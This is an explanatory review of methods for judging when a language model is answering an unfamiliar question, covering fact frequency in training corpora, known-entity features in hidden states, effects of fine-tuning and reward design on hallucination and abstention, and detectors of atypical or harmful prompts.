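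Even with access to the whole training corpus, a score for unusual text would miss many errors. Web corpora contain tax forms, film reviews and Thai text, so most of what users type resembles something in them. But many individual facts appear in them only rarely. The question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" has nearly the same wording, length and topic as one about a forgotten poet, but a model is much more likely to answer the first correctly. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

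### Counting how often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured rarity directly. They used software to find the people, places and things named in five public corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the question's main entity and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The counts are noisy. When they checked one randomly chosen counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

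Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Difficulty alone does not explain the gap, because on another dataset, people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the link is probably causal.

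Using this count as an unfamiliarity score requires knowing the right answer. Counting only documents that mention the question's entity works on average, because facts about famous names are widely repeated. But among questions where the question's entity and the answer's entity shared fewer than five documents, this simpler count no longer correlated with accuracy. A system could instead count documents that mention both the question's entity and the model's proposed answer, but this would score the answer rather than the question, and it would accept some plausible errors. Many documents mention both Dante and Ravenna, where he died, so "Ravenna" would look well supported as his birthplace.

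Undisclosed training data is a smaller obstacle. The counts from the five public corpora had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a public corpus can probably substitute for an undisclosed one. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI never released, by scaling up the counts from a public corpus.

They also extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare questions. That projection extends a trend far beyond the models it was fitted to, but the 2026 review suggests that scale alone has not solved the problem. Search helped much more. GPT-Neo models no longer had low accuracy on rare facts when each question came with three Wikipedia paragraphs from a simple search engine. A rarity score might therefore be most useful for deciding when to search. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset about obscure entities, extends the study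 of rare knowledge from recalling facts to commonsense reasoning.

Likelihood can identify rare statements without counting how often they occur. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) defines a statement as rare if a pretrained model gives it low likelihood compared with statements of similar length and format. Comparing statements of similar length avoids the problem that made raw likelihood rank newsgroup posts backwards. GPT-4's ability to identify incorrect statements was 21% lower on the rare statements than on the common ones. Likelihood can't separate rarity from falsehood, though, since a model may give a widely repeated myth a higher likelihood than an obscure truth.

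Membership tests check only whether a particular text was in the training data. A typical test looks at whether the model gives the text a higher likelihood than expected, sometimes by taking the ratio of that likelihood to a second model's. This helps researchers find copied passages or leaked exam questions, but it is less useful for a chatbot because most user questions are new strings, even when the facts behind them appear in thousands of documents. A low membership score on the Dante question would mean only that the training data didn't contain that exact wording.

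### Features that respond to known names

Hidden states can show whether a name is one about which the model can recall facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

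$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant and most of the activations $a_j$ are zero for any one input. A direction $d_j$ often corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, and researchers call it a feature.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities, then looked for features that separated the two groups for all four types. The features that did this best were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

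They then added a feature's direction to the hidden states while the model was answering. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiment shows that these directions can cause such effects but is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

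Anthropic described a similar mechanism in a 2025 study of the circuits inside one of its Claude models. In that account, the model refuses by default, and known-entity features suppress the refusal when a familiar name appears. These features can misfire, which would explain some confident falsehoods. Suppose a user asks where a famous footballer's grandmother was born. The footballer's name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal even though the model has not stored the grandmother's birthplace. The model still has to produce a next token, and the question calls for a city. The softmax divides the probability among the remaining continuations, so a plausible but wrong city, perhaps the footballer's own birthplace, can get most of it.

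This also fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the frequency of the question's entity stops predicting accuracy when the fact itself is rare. A feature that responds to the entity's name is least informative in such cases. It works better on invented people and misspelt titles, where all information about the entity is missing.

Features may still contain information that stated confidence lacks. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, although its internal features distinguished them from known ones. In another experiment, they excluded refusals and looked for features whose activation just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature in the first-generation Gemma 2B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2%. On ordinary web text, it was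 active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Measuring the model's token probabilities on the same questions would show how much of this separation confidence already captures.

### Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning

Whether a model refuses or invents an answer may depend on a fairly small part of its training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar query. Models tend to produce nonsense on queries unlike their fine-tuning data, and plausible falsehoods on queries that look like the fine-tuning data but need knowledge missing from pretraining. The researchers studied the second kind in Llama 2 7B and measured unfamiliarity by the pretrained model's errors. For TriviaQA, they sampled twelve answers to each question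 from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones.

Their explanation starts from the fine-tuning examples whose answers the pretrained model has no way to work out. The model can still reduce its loss on these examples by learning what their answers look like as a group. The best single guess for all of them is

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y), s_i\big),$$

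where $s_i$ is the target answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. With the ordinary log loss, this is just the mix of answers among the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half C, a 50/50 guess costs 0.69 per example, compared with 1.39 for an even split over four letters. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

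An experiment on MMLU changed only the unfamiliar finetuning examples. When their answers were spread evenly over A to D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached 25% each. When the answers were half B and half C, the predictions approached that split instead. A second experiment, on TriviaQA, replaced the answers to unfamiliar finetuning examples with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to randomly chosen examples, the model's abstentions no longer varied with familiarity.

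Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, worked similarly. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the average reward for answering is $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$. When the reward for abstaining was also −3, guessing was never worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for abstaining was 0, answering was better on average only if $p$ was above 60%, and the model abstained more and more.

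These results matter for calibration because a model's confidence on an unfamiliar question partly reflects the answers its developer attached to unfamiliar training examples. If those answers were spread evenly, confidence would fall, which is the goal of distance-aware methods. If nearly all of them were the same, the model should be highly confident even without the relevant knowledge. Kang and colleagues did not test that extreme case, but their B-and-C experiment is a milder version of it.

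They also applied the idea to longer texts, where a separate model often supplies the rewards. A reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 greatly overestimated the quality of unfamiliar answers. When they trained it on graded samples from Llama 2 itself, most unfamiliar samples were wrong and so had low rewards, and the overestimation disappeared. Using the reward model trained on Llama 2 samples raised the share of true facts from 53% to 64% in generated biographies and from 54% to 80% in summaries of films and books.

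This measure of unfamiliarity needs questions with known answers, so it can be used to prepare training data but not to flag a user's question as unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar, and that they fine-tuned each model for a single task.

### Typical behaviour as the reference

Another group of methods leaves the corpus out and compares an input or an answer with normal behaviour, either the model's or its users'. Hallucinations, in this literature, are fluent answers that are false. Liu and colleagues treat each step of writing as a classification in which the classes are the words of the vocabulary, then adapt two detectors from image classification. Let $h$ be the last hidden state, $w_c$ the output weights for token $c$, and $\hat{c}$ the top token. The first score is

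$$s(h) = \cos(w_{\hat{c}},\, h - \mu)\,\lVert w_{\hat{c}} \rVert,$$

where $\mu$ should be the average hidden state over the training data. Since nobody can compute that, they use the point where all tokens have logits as nearly equal as possible. For models without bias terms in the output layer, such as their Llama 3.2 model, that point is zero, and the score reduces to the top logit divided by the length of $h$.

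The second score measures how far $h$ would have to move before another token became the top one, again divided by the length of $h - \mu$. For example, if two tokens have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the hidden state is (4, 1), the logits are 4 and 1, the confidence is 95%, the first score is 0.97 and the second is 0.51. Doubling the hidden state to (8, 2) raises the confidence to 99.8% but leaves both scores unchanged. In this form, the scores are similar to confidence with the effect of length removed, and they no longer use a reference set. Liu and colleagues also tried estimating $\mu$ from a set of training questions, which lowered the AUROC on one test from 66.1% to 62.8%.

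The scores are averaged over all tokens of an answer. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems. Semantic entropy samples several answers (three here), groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups.

| Model and questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Top-token score | Boundary score |
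|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | 63.2% | 60.6% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA | 72.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CSQA | 61.9% | 59.1% | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 71.5% | 66.8% | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AQuA | 71.7% | 69.6% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

The gains over perplexity are consistent, and computing the scores adds only about 2% to the time per token. But Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Rare facts cause the most trouble on such questions.

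Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, keep a reference set but fill it with prompts that the model answers reliably, much like the sets of correct answers used with token distances. They sample 20 answers to each prompt, and a prompt qualifies if at least 18 of them resemble the correct one. Four existing scores then measure how much the answers to a new prompt disagree. For each score, the method computes a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of reference prompts that score at least as high:

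$$q = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference scores} \geq t\}}{1 + n}$$

Here $t$ is the new prompt's score and $n$ is the number of reference prompts. If 19 of 1,000 reference prompts score at least as high as the new one, $q$ is about 0.02.

The method sorts the four p-values and compares each with its own limit. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the limits are roughly 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Two p-values of 0.02 are enough to flag a prompt, but one alone is not. In theory, this caps the share of reliable prompts that the method flags, provided there are enough reference prompts and they resemble the new ones. The main experiments used 1,000 reference prompts, which were too few for a strong guarantee, and Li and colleagues set the limits empirically.

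Across four models and two datasets, the combination had the best AUROC in six of eight tests, with values between 82.9% and 96.6%. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it was best in only three of eight tests but avoided the worst failures. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 88.0% of unreliable prompts, compared with 57.3% for a score based on shared wording. The combination requires 20 answers for every question.

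### Flagging atypical prompts

*Trust The Typical* applies the same idea to safety. Most filters for harmful prompts learn from harmful examples, so an attacker can look for a form that the examples don't cover. This method learns only from about 40,000 ordinary prompts, from three public collections of instructions, and flags whatever differs from them. Three sentence-embedding models turn each prompt into vectors. For each model, the method computes four numbers that describe how the prompt's nearest neighbours overlap with those of the reference prompts. An anomaly detector fitted to ordinary prompts then turns the twelve numbers into a score. Two of the four numbers depend on neighbours among the other incoming prompts, so by these definitions a prompt's score could change with the prompts that come in alongside it.

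The table shows the share of ordinary prompts that the version with a one-class support vector machine flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful prompts. The last column shows the lowest such share among the other filters and detectors compared.

| Source of harmful text | AUROC | Ordinary prompts flagged | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
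| Davidson (hate speech) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 73.8% |

The claimed 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval is relative to a filter that flagged 75.2%. Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, flagged 51.7% in the same comparison and did slightly better than the new method on Civil Comments.

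The test design also favours novelty detectors. Harmful prompts came from each benchmark and ordinary ones from the instruction collections, so a detector could do well by telling tweets from instructions, and it might flag a harmless tweet too. When both sides came from one source, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, no method did much better than chance. *Trust The Typical* explains that the preferred replies already contain a lot of profanity, so the reference set included what the method was meant to detect. As a counterexample, it cites an attack that disguises harmful requests as study questions, which the method detected with an AUROC of 98%. But those requests may share a recognisable style, and testing harmless study questions in the same style would show whether the method detects the harm.

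For wrong answers, the method has little to offer. A question about a forgotten poet's birthplace is a perfectly typical prompt.

### Scoring the question or the answer

Much of the disagreement over what counts as unfamiliar comes from mixing scores of the input with scores of the answer. The signals for general-purpose models fall into the following groups.

| Signal | What it scores | What it requires |
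|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the question's entity | Input | A corpus similar to the training data |
| Frequency of entity and proposed answer together | Answer | The same corpus |
| Membership test | Input | Token probabilities |
| Known-entity features | Input, specifically the name | Hidden states and a sparse autoencoder |
| Feature that precedes wrong answers | Doubt about the answer | Hidden states and graded answers |
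| Errors of the pretrained model | Doubt about the answer | Correct answers, so only before deployment |
| Top-token and boundary scores | Doubt about the answer | Hidden states and output weights |
| Multiple testing | Doubt about the answer | 20 sampled answers and a set of reliable prompts |
| *Trust The Typical* | Input | About 40,000 ordinary prompts |

Known-entity features are a borderline case. A system can read them before the model answers, but Ferrando and colleagues selected them by whether the model got facts about the entity right. They are also the only signal in the table that scores the input and still responds to missing knowledge, at least when the model lacks knowledge of the entity as a whole.

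Developers have disclosed more about training models to refuse than about checking individual questions. Google stated in its Gemma 2 technical report that training data encouraging refusals improved factual accuracy, and Meta documented fine-tuning Llama 3.1 for the same purpose. As Ferrando and colleagues describe them, both disclosures concern training data rather than a score computed for each question. According to Kang and colleagues, such training would implicitly teach a model to detect unfamiliar questions if the refusals were attached to questions that the pretrained model couldn't answer. Attaching them to arbitrary questions would only teach the model to refuse more often.

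Claude Opus 4.7 abstained much more often than GPT-5.5 on the MSQA questions. Different refusal training or different knowledge could explain the gap, and outsiders cannot tell which.
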